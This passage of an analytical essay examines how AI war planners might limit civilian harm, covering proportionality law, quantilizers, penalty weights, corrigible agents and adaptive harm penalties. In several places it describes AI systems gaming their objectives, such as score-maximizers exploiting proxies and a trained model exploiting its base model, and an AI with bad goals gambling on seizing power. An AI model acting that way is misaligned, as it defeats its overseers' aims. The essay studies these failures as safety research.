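People make a related mistake when they draw the diagrams themselves. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An officer who thinks Plan A2 is justified may therefore sincerely see the displacement as a side effect, while one who thinks the plan is monstrous sees it as the plan's purpose. To limit this bias, staff should settle the diagram before they discuss whether the plan is acceptable.

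### Does intention matter?

Some philosophers think intention has no bearing on whether an act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a facility next to a hospital. She finds it absurd to tell him to examine his intentions, because the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world outside him. T. M. Scanlon adds that permissibility concerns what people can choose, and nobody can choose what to see as a reason. He thinks a bad intention shows a fault in how someone decided but doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. McMahan wrote in 2009 that such objections had probably made the doctrine a minority view among moral philosophers.

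McMahan defends the doctrine. He replies to Thomson that the terror bomber already has his reason for bombing and can sensibly ask whether he may act on it. He replies to Scanlon that people can deliberate about which reasons are acceptable and decide to act on those. Scanlon's objection is even weaker for an AI planner, because its designers largely decide what it will treat as a reason when they write its objective.

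Kamm argues that the terror bomber's victims can't complain about his motive, since the tactical bomber would have killed them too. McMahan answers with a case in which a murderer is about to kill an innocent man. You may let the man die if saving him would break several of your bones. But you may not shoot him first so that his organs can save other people, even though he would die at about the same time either way. If killing him is worse than letting him die, the fact that he is no worse off doesn't settle whether he can complain. Kamm and Thomson both accept that killing is often worse than letting die, so they can't easily dismiss the comparison.

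Even if Thomson is right about a single raid, intention helps to predict the next one. If both bombers learned that the hospital was empty, the tactical bomber would still take off, while the terror bomber would look for another target. McMahan thinks a commander may permissibly send a skilled terror bomber on a justified raid, because the commander is mainly responsible for what the pilot does. But a government that relies on a planner for thousands of decisions can't inspect each one as carefully as that raid. Whatever philosophers conclude about blame, the government has good reason to find out which harms the planner treats as useful.

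### The proportionality rule in law

The law of war draws a similar line. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans attacks directed at civilians, including those meant to spread terror. It also bans attacks on military targets if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) explains that this proportionality rule appears once in Article 51 and twice in Article 57. Article 57 also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce the harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the rule. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but lawyers generally agree that the rule is also part of customary law, which binds countries that haven't ratified it.

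Plan A2 would probably be illegal regardless of how anyone weighed its harms. Article 54 forbids attackers from disabling drinking-water supplies to deny civilians water, even if the motive is to make them move away.

The proportionality rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. Gillard counts a particular harm if the attack would cause it and the attacker could reasonably have foreseen it. Deaths from disease after a strike on a water plant can therefore count, even if they come weeks later. She includes disease as a form of injury and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, though it is hard to measure. Damage to the natural environment also counts.

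It is less clear whether displacement and economic loss count, because the treaty's list doesn't mention them. A bombed shop is damage to a civilian object, but income that a port loses because insurers keep ships away doesn't clearly fit any of the list's three categories. A family's ruined house counts, but the five years they then spend in a camp may not. Some scholars and aid groups want lawyers to read "injury to civilians" to include long-term and indirect harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned of an opposite trend, in which some interpretations define military advantage ever more generously but leave out long-term effects on civilians.

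An AI planner that followed only this rule would count most civilian deaths and some economic damage, but it would ignore much else that leaders care about, such as the loss of an ally or later hatred. Like the casualty cut-off values, the rule applies to each attack, not to the campaign as a whole.

### Must incidental harm be the lesser effect?

The lawyer Luigi Daniele argued in 2024 for a much stricter reading, in which harm to civilians is "incidental" only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. On this reading, if an attacker expects to hit at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military targets, the attack is indiscriminate and illegal, however great the military advantage. A strike on one rocket launcher that would probably kill two civilians would be illegal even if the launcher were about to kill a hundred people.

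Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025), replies that harm is "incidental" if it is an undesired consequence of an attack on a military target, however large it is. The word "excessive" deals with the amount. He also points out that when the treaty was negotiated, several countries opposed any proportionality rule because it would seem to permit the killing of civilians. Others thought a total ban unrealistic, since soldiers and civilians are often close together, and the negotiators compromised by tying the rule to the precautions in Article 57. Sari fears that armies would ignore a law they could not obey without losing.

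Sari's reading fits the wording better, because "excessive" would be nearly redundant if any harm larger than the military effect were already illegal. Counting targets is also a crude measure, since a rifleman and a missile battery would each count as one. But a definition based on what the attacker desires is hard to apply to an AI planner that is indifferent to deaths. The relevant desires would have to be those of the officer who approves the plan, and he may know little about why the planner chose it.

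### Can a machine judge what is excessive?

Critics of AI in targeting argue that no formula can decide when civilian harm is excessive. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the law relies on what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith in the circumstances. They fear that a number will look more objective than it is, and that officers with seconds to decide will approve whatever the software recommends. Over time, officers may also lose the skill to disagree with it.

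Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, is more accepting of AI. He argues that commanders have always had to judge proportionality without knowing what their weapons would do. In the Second World War, half of American bombs typically landed more than about 1,200 feet from their targets. In a 1944 raid on a Japanese steelworks, 47 bombers dropped 376 bombs, and only one hit the target area. By the Vietnam War, laser guidance had cut the typical miss to about 25 feet. Chapa thinks that if the proportionality principle could govern bombing in 1944, it can govern weapons that use AI.

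The comparison is fair for a guided missile but weaker for a planner. Engineers can drop hundreds of bombs on a test range and measure how far they miss, but nobody can run the same war hundreds of times to see how often a planner underestimates the number of deaths. Chapa's conclusion is still useful. He distinguishes between judging a commander by the evidence available at the time and judging the action by what happened, and argues that armed forces have a duty to bring the two judgements closer together. They can do so by improving the software and training commanders to recognise when it is likely to fail. Without that duty, a commander who trusted a forecast of 600 deaths might be blameless when 3,000 people died, and the armed force would have no reason to build a better planner.

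The critics are right that a formula can't settle the hard cases, though human commanders also disagree about these. An AI planner could still help by rejecting plans that any reasonable commander would reject, such as flattening a village to destroy one truck, but it shouldn't have the power to approve the others. Article 57 places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and a court can question a colonel about his reasons but can't punish software. To keep his judgement independent, the colonel could rank a sample of the plans before he sees the planner's scores. If the two rankings disagree, he would have to work out why before the attack.

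## Would choosing among human plans limit the unforeseen costs?

A penalty covers only harms that somebody has listed or measured, and a template based on double effect covers only those drawn in its diagram. Human staffs avoid many harms that nobody has written down. If a government asked a thousand trained staffs to stop the rocket fire, very few would propose emptying the region first, even if no order forbade it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a design called the quantilizer that lets a machine draw on this restraint. MIRI's *New paper* describes it as a compromise between a human and a machine that maximizes its score.

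### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer that planned military operations would work in three steps:

1. It starts from a trusted set of plans, called the base distribution, such as the plans that trained staffs would write for this operation. If one staff in twenty would write a certain plan, that plan makes up 5% of the set.
2. It ranks the plans by their chance of achieving the stated aim.
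3. It picks at random from the best fraction of the set, written q. With q at 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

Throwing out nine-tenths of the set makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as before, and no plan can gain more than that:

P(quantilizer picks the plan) ≤ P(a staff writes the plan) / q

Now multiply both sides by the plan's hidden cost, which is the harm that the ranking ignores, and add up over all the plans:

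expected hidden cost ≤ average hidden cost of the staffs' plans / q

If the staffs' plans would cause 500 deaths on average and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's choice would cause at most 5,000 on average. If one staff in 1,000 would write a disastrous plan, the quantilizer would choose that plan at most once in 100 draws. These limits hold for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, as long as the hidden cost is never negative. No other way of choosing can guarantee the same limits and do better on the stated aim.

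*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good one, but a machine that searches for the highest score might pick the rotten one every time.

Suppose 1,000 staffs each wrote a plan for the invented operation. Of these, 550 would write something like Plan C, 399 something like Plan B, 50 something like Plan A, and one would write Plan A2, which empties the region. The 1,000 plans average 500 deaths. Plans A and A2 tie for first place.

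| q | Chance of success | Expected deaths | Guaranteed ceiling | Chance of Plan A | Chance of Plan A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the staffs) | 0.67 | 500 | 500 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 800 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 2,950 | 50,000 | 98% | 2% |

With q at 0.1, the quantilizer almost never chooses Plan A2, but it chooses Plan A half the time, because Plan A makes up half of the top tenth of the plans staffs would write. Even with q at 0.5, it does worse than choosing Plan B, which has a 0.80 chance of success and causes 600 deaths. So a quantilizer is a poor way to deal with a harm that staff could have listed.

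A quantilizer works much better alongside a penalty. With the earlier penalty on deaths, a planner that maximized its score would always choose Plan A2, which displaces 900,000 people. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 would choose Plan B, which ranks second, 99% of the time, so the expected number displaced would be 108,000. The penalty limits deaths, and the random draw limits the harm that the penalty missed. An officer could undo part of this by asking for several draws. If he always took the highest-scoring of five, he would get Plan A2 about 5% of the time.

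### What the human plans have to show

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Mainly, the plans people demonstrate must account for whatever their instructions leave out. If a government forgets to mention refugees, for example, its staffs' plans must still treat refugees reasonably well. More exactly, the average hidden loss in the demonstrated plans must be no more than some number k.

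Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Suppose that 90% of the staffs' plans would each save 300 people whom the ranking ignores, and the other 10% would each kill 3,700. The average is a net loss of only 100 lives, which suggests a ceiling of 1,000 with q at 0.1. But if the deadly plans are also the most likely to succeed, they fill the top tenth, and the quantilizer picks one of them every time. Carey's version of the guarantee allows for this by including c, the largest possible hidden benefit:

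expected hidden loss ≤ k / q + c × (1 − q) / q

When k is 100 and c is 300, the ceiling is 3,700. War has hidden benefits, including the 300 lives that Plan C saves.

Carey also proved that the quantilizer loses its advantage if hidden benefits have no upper limit. If hidden harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top-ranked plan or copying the staffs exactly, depending on the numbers. If harms are unlimited too, only exact copying guarantees anything. For one operation judged over one year, the number of people in the region limits both harms and benefits. Over fifty years, a war can change a whole part of the world for better or worse, so any limit would be too high to be useful.

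### Three test games

Carey tried quantilizers in three simple games, using recordings of people playing them. In each game, the agent's score left out something the designer wanted.

| Game | What earned points | What a score-maximizing agent did | Quantilizers compared with copying people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Moving to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish | Somewhat worse |
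| Hopper | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q at 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video Pinball | The ordinary game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept bouncing | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the score-maximizing agent in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong. The weak result in pinball is surprising, because pinball was the only game for which the theory offered any guarantee. One possible reason is a shortage of examples, because the top tenth of 380 recorded games is only 38. An armed force would have the same problem, since complete campaign plans are much scarcer than pinball games.

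### Would military plans make a good base distribution?

Armed forces have staff colleges, written doctrine and archives of plans, so they could assemble a base distribution more easily than most organisations. But human plans leave out what human planners overlook. If most staffs stop thinking about refugees once the refugees have crossed a border, the average hidden cost of their plans is already high, and the quantilizer may multiply it by ten.

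Past plans can be worse than careless. In March 1945 American staffs planned the firebombing of Tokyo, which killed about 100,000 people in one night. If one plan in fifty in the archive destroys a city, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 could choose such a plan up to one time in five. Officers could remove plans that would be illegal today, or ask present-day staffs to write new ones. Removing plans would be much easier than listing every possible harm in advance, because an officer can often recognize a monstrous plan without being able to define one beforehand.

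The planner must not write the base distribution itself. A reader commenting on *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, an online introduction, asked whether a superintelligence could produce thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. If the planner listed the candidates, it could fill the top tenth with a thousand versions of Plan A2. If the frequencies come from human staffs, all the versions together still have only a 1-in-1,000 chance.

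Choosing among human plans is harder for new kinds of war. Few staffs have planned a war between large swarms of autonomous drones, so developers would probably train a language model on existing plans and have it guess what staffs would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a common method similar to this one, in which developers train a language model to earn a high score while penalizing it for straying from a base model that imitates people. In an unprecedented situation, a sensible base model lacks the data to predict with certainty what people would do, so it gives some probability to many behaviours that people would never choose. One of these is maximizing the score, which is hard to rule out because it takes so few words to describe. The trained model can then adopt that behaviour without straying far from the base model.

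Cohen and colleagues proved that more training data does little to solve this, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. When they trained the model Mixtral in this way, it exploited the weakness. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

A quantilizer that relied on an imitator would have a similar weakness. Suppose no staff would respond to a drone swarm by emptying a region, but the imitator gives that response a 1 in 100 chance because its training data included nothing like the situation. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer could choose that response one time in ten and still stay within its limit.

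### A campaign of many decisions

The factor of ten applies to a single draw. Suppose a planner decides separately whether to close the border crossings, cut power to the water pumps, and stop aid convoys. One staff in ten would choose each measure, independently of the others, so only one in 1,000 would choose all three and leave the population trapped without water. If each measure makes success more likely, each falls in the top tenth, and a quantilizer that draws separately for each decision will always choose all three, which makes the combination 1,000 times as likely.

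Costs that add up across decisions are less of a problem. If the deaths from each decision don't depend on the other decisions, the expected total stays within ten times the human total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions under a similar assumption, and gives an efficient way to compute the result. The assumption fails for thirst in a sealed-off region, where the deaths from one decision depend on the others.

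The planner could instead draw one plan for the whole campaign, including responses to whatever the enemy might do, which would keep the factor at ten. But staffs rarely write plans that detailed, and they rewrite their plans once the fighting starts. Each rewrite that involves a new draw multiplies the factor again.

### Familiar plans and a clever enemy

An enemy who has read the same doctrine can prepare for the usual plans, because the random draw hides which plan is coming but not what kind. If those preparations make the familiar plans less likely to work, unusual plans rise in the ranking, and staff know least about the side effects of unusual plans.

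Randomness also gives some protection against deception. An enemy might plant false reports that make one plan score highest, and a planner that maximizes its score would choose that plan. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes false. It finds that choosing at random among highly rewarded states limits the damage if false rewards are rare. The guarantee can be weak, though, and an enemy would try to make false rewards common.

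The largest drawback is that the planner can achieve less, because the method limits how often it chooses any rare plan, whether brilliant or atrocious. If only one staff in 10,000 would think of Plan D, the lasting settlement, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would choose it at most once in 1,000 draws. Lowering q to 0.0001 would let it choose Plan D regularly, but the guarantee would then allow up to 10,000 times the staffs' average hidden cost.

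A planner limited to human plans offers little to a government that wants ideas no human would have. The government still gets better choices among human plans, and in the table the chance of success rises from 0.67 to 0.85. Marklund and colleagues' result that some limit on a machine can be better than none is a reason to give up the more original plans, but a government losing a war might not be willing to.

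### An optimizer in disguise?

Some critics think a quantilizer is little more than an optimizer limited to short answers. If the staffs' plans are put in a long random list and q is 0.1, about one plan in ten belongs to the top tenth, so a number between 1 and 10 is usually enough to identify one. That takes about log₂(1/q) bits, or 3.3. With q at one in a million, it takes about 20. An optimizer allowed to send only that many bits, plus a fixed number to describe the list, would pursue the goal about as well as the quantilizer. Researchers had already considered making AI safe by restricting its output and were mostly dissatisfied, so the critics see no reason to trust this version.

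The reply is that the quantilizer is safer than the optimizer, though both are equally good at reaching the goal. The optimizer picks one plan, which may contain all the hidden harm, while the quantilizer spreads its choice over many. The critics' argument also assumes that a short message can specify almost anything, including a program for a new AI, but staffs rarely put such a program in a plan. Still, the critics are right to distrust a very small q, because a guarantee that the harm will be at most a million times that of human plans is worthless.

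A quantilizer might also build an optimizer and leave the decisions to it. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would rarely do so if delegating to a maximizer is bizarre under its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* expresses less confidence because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method in the agents it builds. MIRI's answer is weaker still for military planning in 2026, because staffs already hand parts of their work to software that ranks options, so a plan that delegates targeting to an optimizer would not look bizarre.

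### Has anyone built one?

To use a quantilizer for war planning, a developer would train a model to imitate human planning staffs, have it write 1,000 plans, score them, and pick one at random from the best 100. Nobody seems to have trained a quantilizer at scale. A researcher answering a question on Forethought's newsletter said how to train one is "an open problem". A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* thinks it should not be hard with a language model, but expects the result to perform too poorly to be useful.

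Many developers already use a similar method called best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A plan can win only if it is among the N answers, so it becomes at most N times as likely as before. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q at 0.1. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that the scoring program may be accurate only for typical answers, so the winning answer's score may be wrong. The paper proposes subtracting points from unfamiliar answers. A planner with this correction would lower Plan A2's score for being strange, and probably Plan D's too.

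In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) drop the ranking altogether. Their agent aims for an acceptable range, as when someone sends it to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. A government could ask for a chance of success between 0.75 and 0.85, which Plan B satisfies but Plans A and A2 don't. But the range applies to averages, so a lottery with a 70% chance of Plan A2 and a 30% chance of Plan C would also qualify, with an average chance of success of 0.795. Dima and colleagues suggest additional safety rules for choosing among acceptable actions.

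Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the one before, so that they prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is for an AI with bad goals to prefer a small, reliable payment to a gamble on seizing power. The paper acknowledges that this fails for an AI that is nearly certain its rebellion would succeed. The training also does little about unstated costs, since the deaths under Plan A would not cost the AI any money.

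Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026) trained four language models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, to behave like a risk-averse character described in writing. The training worked much better in Google's Gemma models than in the Qwen models. In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to choices about saving lives, where a war planner would need it most. The largest model was also too cautious on every question where the gamble was close to worthwhile.

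Among related methods, the one that best fits military practice hands control to a person when the agent is unsure. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a huge loss as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. When its forecast of reward drops below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. The mentor also takes over at random moments, less and less often over time, so that the agent can learn.

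Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time, and that, if the imagined loss is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause any disaster that a short program could recognise. But the required loss doubles with each extra bit in that program, and no computer can run the agent in its exact form. Like a quantilizer, the agent can't tell good surprises from bad ones, and it might build a successor without the same restraint.

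In war, the mentor would be a general, and the promise that the agent won't be the first to cause a certain kind of disaster is no help once a general has already caused one. Because war is full of surprises, the planner might also hand over control in the middle of a battle. The general would then have to take charge of a campaign he had not planned, with troops already committed, and might have no safe order to give.

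## How heavy should the penalty be, and should some costs be absolute limits?

Quantilizers work best alongside a penalty, and a general who takes over from a planner has to weigh the same harms himself, so somebody must decide how much those harms count. In the invented operation, with deaths counted from the prewar zero, Plan A beats Plan B only if its ten extra points of success outweigh its 2,400 extra deaths:

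0.90 − 3.0w > 0.80 − 0.6w, which means w < 0.042

Here w is the penalty for every 1,000 deaths. The same sum for Plans B and C gives a crossover at 0.625. In percentage points of success, the results are:

| 1,000 deaths count as much as | Deaths accepted for one point of success | Winning plan |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4.2 points | More than 240 | Plan A |
| 4.2 to 62.5 points | 16 to 240 | Plan B |
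| More than 62.5 points | Fewer than 16 | Plan C |

Any weight therefore implies an acceptable number of deaths for each point of success, even if nobody thought about it. An engineer who sets w to 0.01 just to test the software has accepted 1,000 deaths per point, and the planner will choose Plan A. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, holds developers responsible for the actions of any AI system they create, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It would be safer to leave the weight blank by default, so that the program cannot run until a minister enters one.

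Other security software needs a similar number. *Blameworthiness in Security Games* (2019) describes a program that decides which of two airport terminals to patrol. An attack on the second terminal would be expected to kill 120 people if the guards were elsewhere and 16 if they were there. Patrols cost money, so the designers have to express that cost in lives.

A government that asked experts how many civilian deaths are acceptable would get very different answers. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably experts, officers and ordinary people apply the proportionality rule. Participants included 289 academics and 234 military officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, describes the experts' disagreement as wide enough to cast serious doubt on their practical guidance. Israeli officers tolerated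 fewer civilian casualties than American ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDI study reveals*.

The prime minister may not need an exact number, because Plan B ranks first at any penalty between 16 and 240 deaths per point. Choosing a penalty gets harder when the planner compares thousands of plans, because each plan then ranks first over a much narrower range.

### Limits, priorities and menus

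With a single penalty weight, a large enough gain can justify any number of deaths. A hard limit prevents this. If the limit is 1,000 deaths, the planner discards Plan A and picks Plan B, the remaining plan most likely to succeed.

Lindner and colleagues point out that a weight implies a limit, since the same plan can be the best choice under both. But the two can lead to different choices. Suppose the planner finds a Plan E with a 0.82 chance of success and 1,800 deaths. Under a limit of 2,000 deaths, Plan E beats Plan B, although it raises the chance of success by only two percentage points and causes another 1,200 deaths. Plan E would not be the best choice under any weight, because if the weight were low enough for Plan E to score above Plan B, Plan A would score higher still. A planner with only a limit ignores deaths below it, so it needs a weight as well.

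A strict order of priorities lets a lower goal matter only when the higher ones are tied. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes such an order for agents that people can correct or switch off. From highest to lowest, the goals are:

1. Wait for a person's approval.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Have little impact, according to a version of attainable utility preservation.
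5. Do the task.

The agent still adds everything into one score, but Nayebi sets the weights so far apart that the task can't outweigh the goals above it. For impact and the task, the condition is:

impact weight > (2B / c) × task weight

B is the largest possible size of the task reward, and c is the smallest impact that counts. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, impact must weigh more than 200 times as much as the task. The task reward must have a ceiling, because an unlimited reward could outweigh any penalty. An AI planner rewarded for its chance of success would meet this requirement, since that chance can't exceed 1.

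Nayebi proved that this agent stays correctable in a simplified game, and that small errors in what it learns cause only a small risk of failure. But a correctable agent can still do harm. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi assumed a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutting it down. An officer who approves plans within seconds is unlikely to be that vigilant.

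A planner could also show leaders the whole trade-off without reducing it to a single score. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives should not rank every outcome on one scale. He draws on proofs that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy several principles at once, though most people find those principles compelling. The principles form a circle in which each population must be at least as good as the one before it. He recommends letting systems answer "these can't be compared", and proves that they must leave at least two comparisons in the circle open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it.

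Those proofs concern who should exist and how well off they should be, so they apply only loosely to a year of war, but Eckersley's practical advice is still useful. When a system can't rank its options, he suggests it could ask a person, search for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing, though he thinks none of these is ideal.

A menu also gets long quickly as measures are added. Suppose a planner has 1,000 plans and removes each one that another plan beats on every measure. If the measures are independent, about 7 plans remain when leaders compare only success and deaths, and about 270 remain when they compare success and all five unstated costs. If a cabinet has time to discuss only three of those 270, whoever picks the three makes much of the decision.

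### When every option breaches the limit

If the prime minister set a limit of 100 deaths, all three plans would breach it, and so would doing nothing. The four arrangements would respond differently:

| Arrangement | What the planner does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.1 per 1,000 deaths | Ranks the plans as usual | Plan B, 600 deaths |
| Hard limit of 100 deaths | Rejects every plan | No operation, 500 deaths |
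| Strict order, fewest deaths first | Picks the least deadly plan | Plan C, 200 deaths |
| Whole trade-off | Removes "no operation", which is worse than Plan C on success, deaths and displacement | Leaders choose |

The hard limit does badly here, because rejecting Plan C leaves 300 more people dead. Staff should therefore decide in advance what happens if no plan meets the limit. For instance, the planner could report the smallest breach and ask for a decision. The strict order has a different flaw, because it would rank a plan with 199 deaths and a 1% chance of success above Plan C. Staff could treat all totals below 1,000 as tied, and Plan B would then win on its chance of success, but in setting the width of that band they would again be deciding how many deaths to accept for a better chance of success.

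Absolute limits work better for actions than for totals such as deaths. Whatever the enemy does, a planner can obey bans on cutting off drinking water and on expelling a population, because it can refrain from both. It can't always keep deaths below 100, because the enemy causes some of them. A ban on expulsion would exclude Plan A2 without anyone having to set a penalty for each displaced family.

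### When the planner recommends nothing

A heavy penalty on change can make doing nothing look best, since inaction is often the baseline and so carries no penalty. With the two auxiliary aims used earlier, a ceasefire and the return of refugees, the planner chooses Plan A if λ is below about 0.22, Plan B up to 3.25 and Plan C up to 7.15. Above that it recommends no operation, although 500 people a year would continue to die. Ranking low impact strictly above the task would also lead the planner to recommend no operation.

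Lowering λ until the planner acts may not help. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful values can be very small, and it can even be empty. For example, if the planner judged all three plans to be equally large changes, with a deviation of 1 each, it would choose Plan A for any λ below 0.9 and do nothing for any λ above 0.9, so no value of λ would lead it to choose Plan B.

In the invented operation, a penalty that counts deaths from a prewar baseline of zero avoids this problem. Plan C beats doing nothing however heavy the penalty is, because it leads to 200 deaths instead of 500. If no rockets were killing anyone, a heavy penalty might favor doing nothing, and that could be the right advice. Staff should see the forecast for inaction beside the other plans, so that they can tell whether advice to do nothing is sound or results from a badly set weight.

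### Adjusting the weight after each harm

Leaders could instead choose how often they will tolerate harm, and let the planner find the weight. Overman and Bayati use a penalty based on how far other models' ratings of an action differ from their ratings of a cautious default. They update its weight after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Harm is a number from 0 to 1, α is the target rate, and η sets the size of each step. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one fully harmful action, so λ holds steady when one action in 20 is fully harmful and the rest are harmless. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run average harm can't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the cautious default is harmless and that a heavy enough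 penalty always leads to it.

Tests of the method used two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or killing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose among about five actions at each step. Five overseers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps.

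| | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

Violations came close to the targets in both games, though the 5% target was too strict to reach within 100 steps. The loosest target did not reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but in *Pendragon Rising* it reduced reward by about a fifth. Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations, so the results show that the method can control harms that a model can detect. A harm that the model missed would not have raised the weight.

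Overman and Bayati counted only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond what the least bad available action would cause. By that measure, Plan C would count as harmless despite its 200 deaths, because every alternative is deadlier, so the penalty weight would not rise after it.

An adjustable weight can suit changing conditions better than a fixed one. In another test, an agent crossed a grid where animals were common in summer and rare in winter. When the two methods caused harm about equally often, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. But in a pair of sample journeys, one per season, it harmed 116 animals in total with the adjustable weight and 107 with the fixed one. This can happen because a target for how often harm occurs doesn't limit how many animals are harmed.

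### Late, disputed and irreversible harm

The rule learns only from reported harms. If reports can arrive up to D decisions late, the guarantee allows about D more harmful decisions. On the first day of the Iran war, a one-day reporting delay would have left the weight unchanged for more than 1,000 strikes.

Real delays are much longer. In June, senators tried to withhold Pete Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over its investigation of the Minab school strike (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) shows that lawmakers were still asking for the findings on 13 July, 135 days after the strike. A planner inside the Pentagon could use unpublished findings, but Central Command didn't receive them until April.

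Disputed counts are worse than late ones. Random errors in the reports tend to cancel out over time, but Overman and Bayati show that a consistent bias may not. Khan and Gopal's figures for Iraq imply that the coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in only about 0.65% of air strikes. If the target had been 1%, the rule would have kept lowering the penalty weight even though a fifth of the strikes killed civilians.

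Staff also have to decide how much harm counts as 1. If a strike scores 1 whenever it kills any civilians, a strike that kills one person raises the penalty weight as much as one that kills 150. If 1,000 deaths count as 1 and the target is 0.05, a strike that kills 49 people scores below the target, so the weight falls afterward.

A long-run average also permits early disasters. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, the target is 5%, and the planner keeps choosing a harmful option until λ reaches 1. It will make 11 harmful decisions in a row. If each were a strike on a full school, hundreds of children could die, and later restraint would not undo those deaths. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend separate checks on each action.

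The method would be more useful before a war. In a simulator, staff know about every death immediately and no real people die, so they could run thousands of operations and begin the real one with a weight that has already settled. They should also keep the weight from falling below zero after a long period without harm, since a negative weight would reward the planner for causing harm.

### An enemy who knows the weight

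An enemy who learns that a planner avoids civilian deaths can put civilians next to its launchers. The heavier the penalty, the fewer civilians the enemy needs to put there to change the planner's choice. With a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 deaths, the enemy would have to add 2,100 expected deaths to Plan B to make it tie with Plan C. At 0.5 per 1,000, adding 100 would be enough. Under a hard limit of 1,000 deaths, adding just over 400 would rule Plan B out.

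Armed groups have used human shields with mixed results. In May 1995, after NATO bombed ammunition depots near Pale, Bosnian Serb forces took more than 300 UN peacekeepers hostage and chained some of them to likely targets. NATO stopped the strikes, then began a much heavier campaign in August, when fewer peacekeepers were exposed. In October 2016, the UN human rights office reported that Islamic State had seized nearly 8,000 families around Mosul to use as shields. The offensive against the city continued, and thousands of civilians died. Many of the hostages in Bosnia were soldiers from NATO countries, which may explain why they were more effective shields than Iraqi families. Two cases are too few to be sure, but they are consistent with the idea that shields work best when the attacker values them most.

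A government could keep the penalty's weight secret, as it might a casualty limit. But an enemy who sees that launchers with 5 neighbours get bombed and launchers with 20 do not can estimate the weight. The planner could also give less weight to harm to human shields because the enemy put them in danger, but it would then have a reason to classify ordinary neighbours as shields. Additional Protocol I forbids the use of shields, but it also provides that one side's violation does not release the other from its duties to civilians.

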